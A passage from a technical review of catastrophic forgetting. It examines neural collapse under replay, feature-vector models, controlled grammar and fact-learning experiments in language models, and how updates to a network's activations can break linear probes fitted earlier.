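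Any remaining separation between two old classes lies in directions that don't affect the head's output. Only weight decay acts in those directions. With a learning rate $\eta$ and a decay coefficient $\lambda$, it multiplies every parameter by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each training step, and in the theory the distance between two old class means is multiplied by the same factor. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and about 15,600 steps per task, so the distance would shrink by about 14% per task. Without weight decay it would stay the same.

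To measure separability, they use a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean and $\Sigma_i$ the covariance of old class $i$. After $s$ steps of collapsed training, the ratio is of the order of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{(1-\eta\lambda)^{2s}}\right)^{-1},$$

where $\beta$ (unrelated to the exponent above) now stands for the squared length of the new class means. Old images scatter along the directions the head reads, and the scatter grows with $\beta$. Weight decay thus has two opposite effects: it erases the old signal, but it also keeps $\beta$ and the noise from growing.

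The derivation works out what the gradient does for images in the current training set and then applies the result to old images, although one parameter change can affect the two differently. It also treats activations as proportional to the parameters, but in a ReLU network of $L$ layers without offsets or normalisation, doubling every parameter multiplies the activations by $2^L$. Weight decay would therefore shrink the activations about $L$ times as fast as it shrinks the parameters.

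Lanzillotta and colleagues also intervened on $\beta$ to test its role in forgetting. A new head normally starts with much smaller weights than the trained ones, and they suspected that this makes $\beta$ grow from task to task. Scaling each new head to match the old ones stopped the growth but hardly changed forgetting, so $\beta$ is probably not a main cause of forgetting in these networks.

#### What a small buffer preserves

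Lanzillotta and colleagues model each old class under replay as a mixture, in which a share $\pi$ behaves like collapsed training data and the rest like a class the network never learned. The share rises from 0 with no buffer to 1 when the network replays all the old data. In this model, the long-run signal-to-noise ratio is of the order of $\pi^2/(1-\pi)^2$, which is above zero for any buffer, however small.

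In this sense, even a tiny buffer "guarantees" that old classes stay separable. The ratio is 1 when $\pi$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $\pi$ is 0.1, and two classes with a signal that weak could overlap almost completely. The guarantee also requires each training batch to contain equal numbers of examples from every task. If the old classes are too rare in the batches, their weights in the head become nearly identical and the head can't tell them apart.

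#### Why the head fails anyway

The head learns about the old classes only from the stored examples, and those collapse harder than a full dataset would. An exaggerated example shows the problem. Suppose that replay has pulled the stored images of class A onto the point (2, 0) and those of class B onto (−2, 0). The old images outside the buffer form clouds of radius 1 around (0.5, 3) and (−0.5, −3). Consider a head that answers "A" whenever $x + by > 0$. It classifies the stored images correctly for every value of $b$:

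| Value of $b$ | Stored images | Other old images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% right | 100% right |
| 0 | 100% right | 80% right |
| −1 | 100% right | 0% right |

The stored images all have a second coordinate of zero, so they do not affect $b$ during training. Refitting a probe on the other old images easily finds the best value of $b$, so deep forgetting can be small while shallow forgetting is large.

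Lanzillotta and colleagues identify two distortions in the buffer. Its images vary too little within each class, because 25 images per class (5% of CIFAR-100) can vary in at most 24 of the layer's 512 directions. Its class means also lie further from the overall mean than the true ones. To measure the harm, they built classifiers for Tiny ImageNet directly from class means and covariances, replacing the true values with estimates from the buffer. Ignoring the covariance lowered accuracy sharply, and using the buffer's means lowered it further. With both estimates taken from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own head. They suggest that correcting these distortions would be more efficient than storing more images, but they don't test a method for correcting them.

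The same problem could arise when refitting a probe on examples that the network replayed during training. These examples are a poor sample because their activations may have collapsed in a way that the activations of fresh examples have not.

#### Buffer sizes and accuracies

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or the CUB bird photographs, replaying between 0% and 100% of the old data. Small buffers removed most of the deep forgetting, but the gap between deep and shallow forgetting closed only near 100% replay. Davari and colleagues' replay results fit this, since a larger buffer improved the accuracy of the network's output much more than that of a refitted probe.

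A small buffer protects less when the representation is narrow. In another experiment, Lanzillotta and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into four tasks and squeezed the last layer of a ResNet down to ten activations. With 5% replay, accuracy fell by this many percentage points:

| Setting | Network's own output | Refitted probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental | 52.3 | 26.2 | 26.1 |
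| Domain-incremental | 46.4 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| Task-incremental | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.6 |

In the domain-incremental setting, every task has the same labels but different images. The difference between performance forgetting and representation forgetting is smallest in the task-incremental setting, where new classes can't compete with old ones. In the other two settings, the accuracy of a refitted probe still fell by 26 and 35 points, so a 5% buffer was far from preserving the representation.

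Networks that started from pretrained weights showed almost no deep forgetting, even with little replay. This may mean their features are durable, or that the features were good enough for the old task before the networks trained on it. Unlike Hess and colleagues, Lanzillotta and colleagues didn't compare their networks with ones that had skipped a task.

*Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that replaying old samples can make forgetting worse in networks with more parameters than the data require.

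### How training moves a single feature

Neural collapse describes whole classes at the last layer, whereas Masip and colleagues model individual features at any layer. They write a layer's activations as $a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$, where $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in the input and the vector $\phi_i$ gives the direction and strength of its encoding. Later layers recover the feature with a readout vector $r_i$, chosen so that $r_i \cdot a(x) \approx f_i(x)$. Researchers can also recover the feature from outside the network with a linear probe.

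Features lose allocated capacity when they turn towards each other, and a feature that already overlaps with another also loses capacity when it fades. For example, two features of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees each have a capacity of 0.8. If the first fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 while the other's rises to 0.94.

#### The toy model

To find out when each change happens, Masip and colleagues analyse a network with one layer of feature vectors and a probe $w$ for the new task. The network predicts $\hat{y} = w \cdot a(x)$ and trains on the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\hat{y} - y)^2$. Each step of gradient descent changes the feature vector on average by

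$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{y} - y)\,f_i\big]\,w.$$

A feature vector therefore moves only along the new task's probe, and only to the extent that the feature's presence coincides with errors on the new task. If the new data never activate a feature, $f_i$ is always zero and the feature's vector does not change. This is the best case, but weight decay prevents this by shrinking inactive features too.

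Features that the new data activate but the new task doesn't need are more likely to be lost. Suppose such a feature has the vector (1, 0), the new probe is fixed at (0.6, 0.8), and the correct answer for inputs with only this feature is 0. The network initially predicts 0.6. Training removes the part of the vector that lies along the probe, which leaves (0.64, −0.48). The feature has turned by 37 degrees and shrunk to 0.8 of its original length, and an old probe along the first coordinate now outputs 0.64 instead of 1. A second new probe at right angles to the first would remove the rest of the vector.

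More generally, $p$ new probes in a layer with $m$ activations leave as few as $m - p$ directions in which an unneeded feature is safe from forgetting. This closely resembles the neural-collapse account, in which old classes are preserved only in the directions that the new head does not use.

Masip and colleagues then trained the toy network on five tasks, with 80 features packed into 20 activations and five probes per task. They varied how many features the tasks shared, and whether shared features played the same role (alignment 1), unrelated roles (0.5) or opposite roles (0) in the new task. The next table gives the share of accuracy on old tasks that was lost:

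| Features shared | Alignment of roles | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.21 | near 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| All | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

With no shared features, the original probes lost almost nothing. The largest loss, 0.36, came when the tasks shared all their features but used them in unrelated ways. A feature with conflicting roles is still useful to the network, whereas an irrelevant one can decay.

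In the last row of the table, the refitted probe lost accuracy even though the features had grown longer and gained capacity. Allocated capacity can miss such a loss because it depends on the squares of the dot products between feature vectors, and so ignores their sign. For example, suppose an old task depends on the difference between two features of length 1 whose vectors are 120 degrees apart. The difference has a length of 1.73. If new training reduces the angle to 60 degrees, each feature keeps the same capacity, but the difference shrinks to 1 and other features can obscure it more easily.

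Adding either probes or layers increased the loss of capacity. The extra layers were linear, so they added depth without letting the network compute anything new. They even caused some forgetting when the tasks shared no features, apparently because the feature vectors changed length.

#### A vision transformer

Masip and colleagues used crosscoders to study a vision transformer whose first task was to tell dogs from trucks. The most important feature for that task seemed to respond to background areas, and other features responded to asphalt or grass. Such features stay active on later images but stop being useful in the same way, which is the dangerous situation in the toy model.

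The fading inferred from the rebuilt heads occurred when each task had its own head. When all the classes shared one head, the important features kept their length better but overlapped more. In the toy model with a shared head, the correct score for every old class is zero on the new data, so training also pushes active features away from the old classes' weights. Under cross-entropy loss, this push is strong only while the network still confuses new images with old classes.

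Masip and colleagues found that earlier layers gained capacity over the five tasks, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues found that layers near the input barely changed. Masip and colleagues treat their result as tentative. Their crosscoder had only 192 latents for 128 activations, so it may have missed or merged many features.

### What each account predicts for a readout

The three theories make different predictions for a probe fitted before the update, for a refitted probe and for the network's own head:

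| Account | Old probe | Refitted probe | Network's own head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation discrepancy | No prediction | Loses accuracy over several tasks, then levels off; sooner in deep layers, later in wide networks | No prediction |
| Neural collapse | No prediction for the switch between tasks; afterwards the old signal shrinks slowly | Keeps some accuracy with any balanced replay; without replay, weight decay gradually lowers it | Fails with small buffers, because the stored examples don't determine it |
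| Feature vectors | Fails when the features it reads turn, fade or strengthen | Fails only if features lose capacity or the network packs them differently | A frozen head behaves like an old probe; a shared head also pushes old features away |

The gaps in the column for old probes matter in practice because a rotation can ruin an old probe while leaving the representation discrepancy at zero. Neural collapse describes the end of training on each task, and Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that this omits the early phase, where much of the forgetting probably begins. Even the slow shrinkage that follows could make a probe with a fixed threshold fail. If the two clouds lie around (5, 0) and (1, 0), a threshold of 3 on the first coordinate separates them. If every activation then shrinks by half, the clouds are still separable, but every point falls below 3, so the probe gives the same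 answer for all of them.

Only the feature-vector account applies directly to a probe for a single concept. It predicts that the probe is safest when the new data never activate the concept or use it exactly as before, though the latter can strengthen the feature and make the probe miscalibrated. In the experiments by Anthes and colleagues, most of the lost accuracy came from misalignment, which is possible but not necessary under this account.

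### How far the theories apply to language models

The theorems on representation discrepancy cover fully connected ReLU networks whose layers all have the same width. Language models also have attention and residual connections. Kim and colleagues checked one of their assumptions on vision transformers, but did not test the theorems on them. Their count of tasks also has no clear equivalent when a language model trains on one large mixed corpus.

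Neural collapse requires training to continue until the network makes no mistakes on its training data. A language model can't reach zero error on ordinary text, because many sentences have several reasonable continuations. It also predicts tens of thousands of possible tokens from only a few thousand activations, so the class means can't spread out evenly. The experiment with ten activations for 100 classes tested this shortage of activations on a small scale. The training examples still gathered at their class means and the head still lined up with those means, but the angles between the means varied much more. The standard deviation of their cosines was about 0.3, compared with the usual 0.1. The gap between shallow and deep forgetting remained. Fine-tuning a language model on a few fixed labels until it fits them perfectly would come closer to the theory's conditions, but only in the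 final layer, and people often place probes in the middle of the network.

The feature-vector account assumes that each feature has a single direction, but some features of language models, such as the days of the week, take up several dimensions. The toy model also adjusts each feature vector separately, whereas in a real network the vectors depend on shared parameters. An update that helps one feature can therefore move another that the new data never activate, so inactive features are less protected than the formula implies. None of these theories models the random noise of training or a shift common to all inputs. Either could move activations away from an old probe, even if the new data had nothing to do with the probe's concept.

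## Controlled language experiments in which behaviour changes before the representation

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary language model has learned, so it is hard to tell what further training has removed. Several groups have instead trained language models on an invented grammar or on facts about invented people, so that the researchers know every rule or fact the model held before further training. During that further training, the models usually stop using old knowledge soon but lose it much more slowly.

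### A grammar that loses half its rules

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, which produces the 16 tokens the model receives. At every level, each symbol has six alternative rules, which act as synonyms. No pair can come from two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the hidden tree of symbols that produced them. The grammar allows about 11 trillion sequences.

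The main network had four layers and 12.6 million parameters and was trained for a million steps to predict the next token. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on a reduced grammar that kept only three of the six alternative rules for each symbol at each level. The fine-tuning added no new rules and no explicit penalty for using the deleted ones, which were just absent from the new data.

The generation probe measures behaviour by having the model generate sequences, working out their hidden trees, and counting how often each level uses a deleted rule. This frequency starts at about one half because the original grammar uses all six rules equally often.

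To measure the representation, they took a sequence $x$ built from kept rules and swapped the rule at one hidden node for a deleted rule of the same symbol, which gives a sequence $x'$. They compared the final-layer activations for the two at the second-to-last token, where the model predicts the last one:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\big].$$

Here $\hat h$ holds the $d$ activations, each standardised across inputs. The two sequences have the same hidden symbols at and above the altered node, so a model that treats the rules as synonyms should score close to 1. Replacing the symbol itself instead of its rule gives a lower reference point.

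They also measured how well the model predicted the last token of three kinds of test sequence, all valid in the original grammar. The optimum in this table is the lowest loss possible with full knowledge of the reduced grammar.

| Test sequences | Rules behind the context | Rules leading to the last token | Loss early in fine-tuning | Loss much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept grammar | kept | kept | falls towards the optimum | near the optimum |
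| Deleted grammar | deleted | deleted | rises quickly | still rising |
| Deleted grammar in context | deleted | kept | falls towards the optimum | rises |

The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from one half to almost zero at every level, starting with the level just above the tokens. With $k$ rules kept, the time this took at level $\ell$ was proportional to $k^{\ell/2}$, so with three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

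The similarity score stayed close to 1 throughout this period and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model could still use a context written in deleted rules to predict a continuation written in kept ones. Its loss on such sequences rose at about the time the similarity score fell.

Another test, which doesn't rely on hidden activations, confirms the delay. Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first eight tokens of a sequence from the original grammar and let it generate the other eight. Even when the first half contained deleted rules, the model continued with kept ones, and the two halves usually fitted together. Much later in fine-tuning, it often generated second halves that didn't fit, almost always when the first half contained deleted rules.

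### What the grammar probes can and cannot detect

Luo and colleagues also fitted a linear probe at every layer of each checkpoint to predict the symbol at a hidden node. They trained the probes only on sequences built from kept rules, tested them on sequences in which that node used a deleted rule, and reported the best accuracy across layers. This accuracy stayed high long after the model had stopped generating deleted rules and fell on the same slow timescale as the similarity score.

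They refitted this probe on each checkpoint's activations, so it is not an old probe. It also differs from the refitted probe of Davari and colleagues, which is trained and tested on the same kind of data. If this probe's accuracy falls, the model no longer represents deleted rules in the same way as their kept synonyms. The model might still encode the deleted rules' symbols in some other way, which a probe trained on deleted rules could find.

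Rotating all the activations, as with the two clouds, could make a probe fitted before fine-tuning fail without lowering the similarity score or the accuracy of a probe fitted afterwards. So the long period in which both measures stay high doesn't show that the earlier probe would have kept working.

There is some evidence that the model's features change in the fast phase. Luo and colleagues compared the real network with a linearised copy, whose features stay fixed as its parameters change. The copy suppressed deleted rules at the bottom level on the same timescale as the real network, but took longer at the higher levels. They conclude that changes in its features help the real network suppress the higher-level rules, even while it still treats kept and deleted rules as synonyms.

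Relearning gives a better idea of what the network has lost. Luo and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout fine-tuning and trained each on the original grammar until it generated the deleted rules again. Checkpoints from between the fast and slow changes relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. By the latest checkpoint, relearning was still faster than learning from scratch at the top level, but slower at the lower three. However, relearning time began to rise while the linear probe was still accurate, partly because the model's probability for the deleted rules kept falling. This experiment used a single run.

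### Why one change is fast and the other slow

Luo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning steadily discourages the use of deleted rules but creates no pressure to preserve or damage their representation. The representation then degrades as random parameter changes, caused by sampling differences between training batches, accumulate.

The two processes should depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales updates so that each parameter moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, however large or small its gradient is. If the gradient always pushes a parameter in the same direction, the parameter moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction varies at random, most of the steps cancel and the parameter moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a distance $D$ therefore takes about $D/\eta$ steps when the direction is constant and about $(D/\eta)^2$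 steps when it is random.

Tripling the learning rate $\eta$ should thus make the steady process three times as fast and the noisy one nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues tested this with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. They found that the curves for generating deleted rules coincided when the number of steps was multiplied by $\eta$, while the curves for the similarity score and the linear probe coincided when it was multiplied by $\eta^2$. Late in fine-tuning, the distance between the parameters and their pretrained values also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk.

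In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the continued suppression of deleted rules was causing the slow change. They dropped a wrong token from the loss once its score was more than 8 below the highest, which made it less than a 2,900th as likely as the top token. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the similarity score and the probe's accuracy fell just as before, so continued suppression was not the cause. This doesn't establish that noise was the cause, because the rest of the loss may still have pushed steadily in some direction. The evidence for noise comes mainly from the learning-rate results.

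Luo and colleagues also changed the timing of the slow process. In one set of runs, they moved every parameter a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of the way back to its pretrained value at each step, much like EWC with all parameters equally important. A strong enough pull kept the linear probe's accuracy close to 1 for the whole run. The model still stopped using deleted rules just as quickly, because this required only a small change in the parameters. Strong EWC had made Davari and colleagues' image networks learn new tasks poorly, but here the fine-tuning data contained nothing new to learn.

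Weight decay had the opposite effect. It pulls the parameters towards zero, and so away from their pretrained values, over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, for example, that is 100,000 steps. When this was fewer steps than the slow process would otherwise have taken, the probe's accuracy fell after roughly that many. This agrees with the neural-collapse account by Lanzillotta and colleagues, in which weight decay erodes old classes that the new data do not affect.

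### English, French and Python

To test natural language, Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped generating French within the first 100 steps.

The representation was judged by comparing the model's activations for ordinary French sentences with its activations for the same sentences in scrambled word order. Higher similarity meant that the model was encoding less of the meaning of the French. The similarity rose only after about 100 steps.

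Other tests support this order of events. They compare the bilingual model with one trained only on English, a baseline like Hess and colleagues' exclusion baseline. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on English, the bilingual model recovered its French almost immediately when it returned to bilingual text. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed almost as much training to relearn French as the English-only model needed to learn it. By the end of fine-tuning, a relevant French context helped the bilingual model predict English hardly more than it helped the English-only model. Luo and colleagues found similar results when they fine-tuned on French instead, and when they paired English with Turkish.

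The delay is much shorter in the bilingual model than in the grammar. French was hard to relearn after about 1,000 steps, so the removed language may not stay intact if fine-tuning lasts longer. Luo and colleagues report their learning-rate tests only for the grammar, so it is unclear whether noise is also the cause in the bilingual model. Weight decay can't be essential, because the same pattern appeared without it.

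They also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained them on Python files rewritten to use either four-space indentation or a single way of formatting text strings. They found similar separations between behaviour and representation, but only in limited cases, so their conclusion that the pattern is general rests mainly on the small models.

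### Facts that return after some retraining

Unlike a grammar's rules, which appear in every sequence, a fact about one person may appear in only a few documents. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied how a model forgets such facts, using invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer. They first trained a language model on statements about 100,000 people, then taught it to answer questions about the same people, and finally fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

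Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of the new training. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues trained each checkpoint on half of the original questions for one pass, then tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the tested half recovered to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the one at the end of the new training. They called this "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task.

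This design avoids Hess and colleagues' objection to refitted probes, because a model can't infer a person's random birthday from other people's birthdays. If the model had lost the facts, retraining it on half of the people would hardly have helped with the other half. But retraining changes every parameter, so the result shows that the facts survived somewhere in the network and doesn't show that a linear probe could have read them.

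Forgetting seems to begin in the layers near the input. Zheng and colleagues found that freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the original questions from 11% to 44%, while replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. In the image networks that Ramasesh and colleagues studied, by contrast, the layers near the output changed most and the lowest layers barely changed.

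Zheng and colleagues attribute the recovery to the lower layers' weight updates being nearly at right angles to the earlier ones. They prove that, in a simplified linear network, such updates move the activations almost at right angles to their leading principal component, the direction of greatest variance. But the proof only covers information along that direction and, as with CKA, the classes may differ along another direction with little variance. The retraining experiment is much stronger evidence that the facts survived.

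### Forgetting that reverses without the old data

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain on old questions to bring the facts back. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), some forgotten facts return as the model continues to train only on new ones. This experiment also used invented people, and it split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. An eight-layer transformer learned the facts about 2,000 people from each group, then trained on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

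Recall of A's facts collapsed to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Recall of B's facts hardly changed during A's collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves instead, recall of A and B declined slowly without collapsing.

At the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of A's facts. The model had kept the distinctions among A's facts but ranked answers from the other half higher.

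#### The associative-memory model

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a simple memory that links a key, such as a person and an attribute, to a value, the answer. Each key is a vector

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all keys, $e_i$ is random and belongs to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The memory computes $h_i = W_1 k_i$, rescales this vector to a fixed length, and applies a readout $W_2$ that scores the possible answers.

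The model shows collapse, recovery and erosion together only when the keys share a common part, the new answers are concentrated in one region, and normalisation (the rescaling) is used. As the keys overlap less, the collapse slows until only gradual forgetting remains. Forgetting is also only gradual when the new answers come from both halves. Without normalisation, the facts collapse and never recover.

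The collapse follows from how gradient descent changes $W_1$. Learning a new fact $b$ moves the hidden vector of an old fact $a$ in proportion to the overlap $k_b \cdot k_a$, which is about $\alpha$ for every pair of facts. If $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the new fact's loss with respect to its hidden vector, then every old vector moves by approximately

$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average of $\delta_b$ over the new facts. When the new answers all lie in one half, the individual gradients have a large part in common, which pushes the predictions towards that half. The hidden vectors of the old facts move together by a common shift, and their positions relative to each other barely change.

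This shared movement is fast because all the new facts contribute to it. In the memory's standard setting, there are 128 new facts and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A fact's own gradient reaches its hidden vector with a weight of 1/128, while the average gradient reaches it with a weight of 0.5, which is 64 times as large.

#### Why the shift reverses

Normalisation gives every vector the same length, so a larger common shift shrinks the part that identifies each fact. At first this helps to reduce the loss on the new facts, because their individual parts point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers, and shrinking them raises the loss. Training then reverses the shift, and the model recalls some of the old facts again.

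Palit and colleagues express this as an equation for the length $s$ of the shift:

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the length of the individual part of each vector and $d$ is the number of activations. The margin $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shift's direction favours the right answers to the new facts over the current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. Once the predictions have moved to the correct half, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is close to zero, so the shift grows as long as $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and shrinks once $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is positive. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to $\dot s = \alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, and nothing shrinks the shift.

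The new facts also move each old vector by its own small amount. No term in the equations reverses these displacements, so they accumulate and gradually erode the old facts. Luo and colleagues' slow process also comes from accumulated small changes, but it continues after the model has adapted to the new data, whereas the displacements in this memory slow down as the errors on the new facts disappear.

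#### Removing the shift

To test this account in the transformer, Palit and colleagues calculated how the answer scores for A's facts had changed since fine-tuning began, then subtracted the average change for each attribute. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. The correction requires the old facts, so it can identify the cause of forgetting but is less useful as a repair.

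A second intervention uses only the weights from before and after. Because the common part of the update should concentrate in a single direction, Palit and colleagues removed the largest component (the top singular direction) from the change in each weight matrix. They tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small pretrained language model, using 422 real facts, of which it had answered 87% correctly before fine-tuning. Some runs taught it arbitrary facts about invented people, and others taught it the manufacturers of real products:

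| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The edit also made the model lose many of the new facts, so it might only have undone part of the training. Palit and colleagues therefore compared the models at equal accuracy on the new facts. At 34% accuracy on the facts about products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%, so the edit did more than undo part of the training.

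With facts about products, the old facts never recovered on their own. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shift continues to help and training never undoes it. They acknowledge that the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways, and that they studied only one pretrained model.

### What a common shift does to an old probe

The shift in these experiments spoils the model's own readout, but the same reasoning applies to a probe fitted before the update. Suppose the probe gives an input with activations $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$. If an update moves every activation vector by a distance $s$ along a unit vector $u$, the new score is

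$$w\cdot(h + su) + b = (w\cdot h + b) + s\,(w\cdot u).$$

Every score changes by the same amount, $s(w \cdot u)$, so moving the threshold by that amount restores every decision, as it did for the two clouds. Estimating this amount requires no labels, since it equals the change in the average score on the same inputs.

How much the shift damages a probe depends on the angle between them. In a layer with 512 activations, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{512} = 0.044$ in magnitude, so a shift of length 10 in a random direction would change the score of a unit-length probe by only about 0.44. But Palit and colleagues found a shift towards the new answers, so it is likely to damage a probe for a concept related to those answers more than a probe for an unrelated one.

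If an input also has its own displacement $\varepsilon$, its score changes by a further $w \cdot \varepsilon$. This amount varies between inputs, so it can change how they rank by score, which no new threshold can fix. Different kinds of input may also have different common shifts. Palit and colleagues averaged separately over each attribute, and they note that a pretrained model receives varied prompts, with no single set of activations to average over.

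#### Normalisation changes the spread too

The formula is no longer exact if the probe reads activations after normalisation. The score is then

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{w\cdot h + s\,(w\cdot u)}{\|h + su\|} + b.$$

If the old vectors all have length $\sigma$ and lie at right angles to $u$, the denominator is $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}$ for every input. The shift still adds the same amount to every score, but the gaps between scores are also multiplied by $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}$. If the shift is as long as the old vectors, the spread of the scores falls to 71% of what it was.

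Measurements on the memory model fit this formula. At the bottom of the collapse, the average cosine between the normalised vectors of the old facts had risen from 0.06 to 0.54, and their individual parts had lost about a third of their length. The formula gives the cosine as $s^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$, so at a cosine of 0.54 the individual parts should keep $\sqrt{1-0.54}$, or 68%, of their length.

A shift at right angles to a probe's weights can still break the probe if the vectors are normalised after the shift. For example, suppose vectors are normalised to length 1 (omitting the factor $\sqrt{d}$) and the probe flags inputs whose normalised first coordinate is above 0.5. An input at (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.8. Moving it by 2 along the third coordinate increases its length to $\sqrt{5}$, so its score falls to 0.36 and the probe misses it.

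The order of two inputs can also reverse. For example, the vectors (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.7, 0, −0.71) score 0.8 and 0.7. After a shift of 1 along the third coordinate and normalisation, they score 0.45 and 0.93. The second vector's third coordinate was negative, so the shift shortened the vector, and normalisation then increased its first coordinate.

Researchers often probe the activations between a transformer's layers, before normalisation, so the plain formula applies to a uniform shift at that point. But each layer normalises its input, so a uniform shift in an early layer can become uneven in later layers. Normalisation could produce the mixture of shifted and rescaled scores that Shire and Kim found with their old probes, though the resemblance doesn't show that it did.

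### Traces of facts that a model no longer gives as answers

The probability a model assigns to a statement of an old fact can also be evidence that it retains the fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, twenty invented facts one after another, including one about a metal that melts when cooled. In some runs they repeated the same statement of each fact in two formats, and in others they used 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences.

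After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned from repeated statements and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. In a follow-up, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the type of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. Using varied examples for the ten later facts raised accuracy on the first by 38 points, while the type of training used for the first fact made no clear difference. Palit and colleagues likewise found that how much old knowledge stays accessible depends largely on the content of the new data.

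To look for traces of the forgotten facts, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability that the model assigned to one standard statement of each fact. They scaled it so that 0 is its value in the original model and 1 is its value just after the model learned the fact. In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In those cases, the statement's log-probability had kept a median of 69% of its gain.

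The loss in probability is larger than that figure suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning a fact raised the log-probability of its statement from −40 to −2. If 69% of the gain remains, the log-probability is now about −14. The statement is still far more likely than in the original model, but about 130,000 times less likely than just after training.

The scale also has no equivalent of Hess and colleagues' exclusion baseline. Training on a series of invented facts in the same format may make any statement in that format more likely, including ones the model has never learned. This could account for part of the retained gain, and comparing the retained gain with the change for unlearned statements would show how much.

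Of the 327 wrong answers the model gave in those 54 cases, 69% included content from a fact it had learned later. A shift towards the newest answers would produce this pattern, but O'Neill and colleagues didn't examine the activations, so they can't tell whether one occurred. Training that repeats a statement also changes the weights more than training on varied examples does, which could explain some of the difference between the two methods.

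Some of the failures may reflect general damage. After training on the twenty facts with varied examples, the model's score on general questions fell from 81% to 62%. It still correctly answered 77% of questions that required applying a learned fact when the prompt restated that fact, so it had kept much of its ability to use such information. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether forgotten answers could be decoded from the hidden activations or how the model lost access to them.

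## Pretrained language models after sequential fine-tuning and continued pretraining

A language model can lose what it has learned from natural text during two kinds of later training. In sequential fine-tuning, the model learns one labelled task after another, such as sorting news articles and then rating reviews. In continued pretraining, it continues to predict text, but on a new corpus, such as computer code.

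### Fine-tuning on one labelled task after another

The early probing studies used BERT, which Google released in 2018, and close relatives such as RoBERTa. These models turn text into vectors for a classifier and do not generate text. They are very small by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

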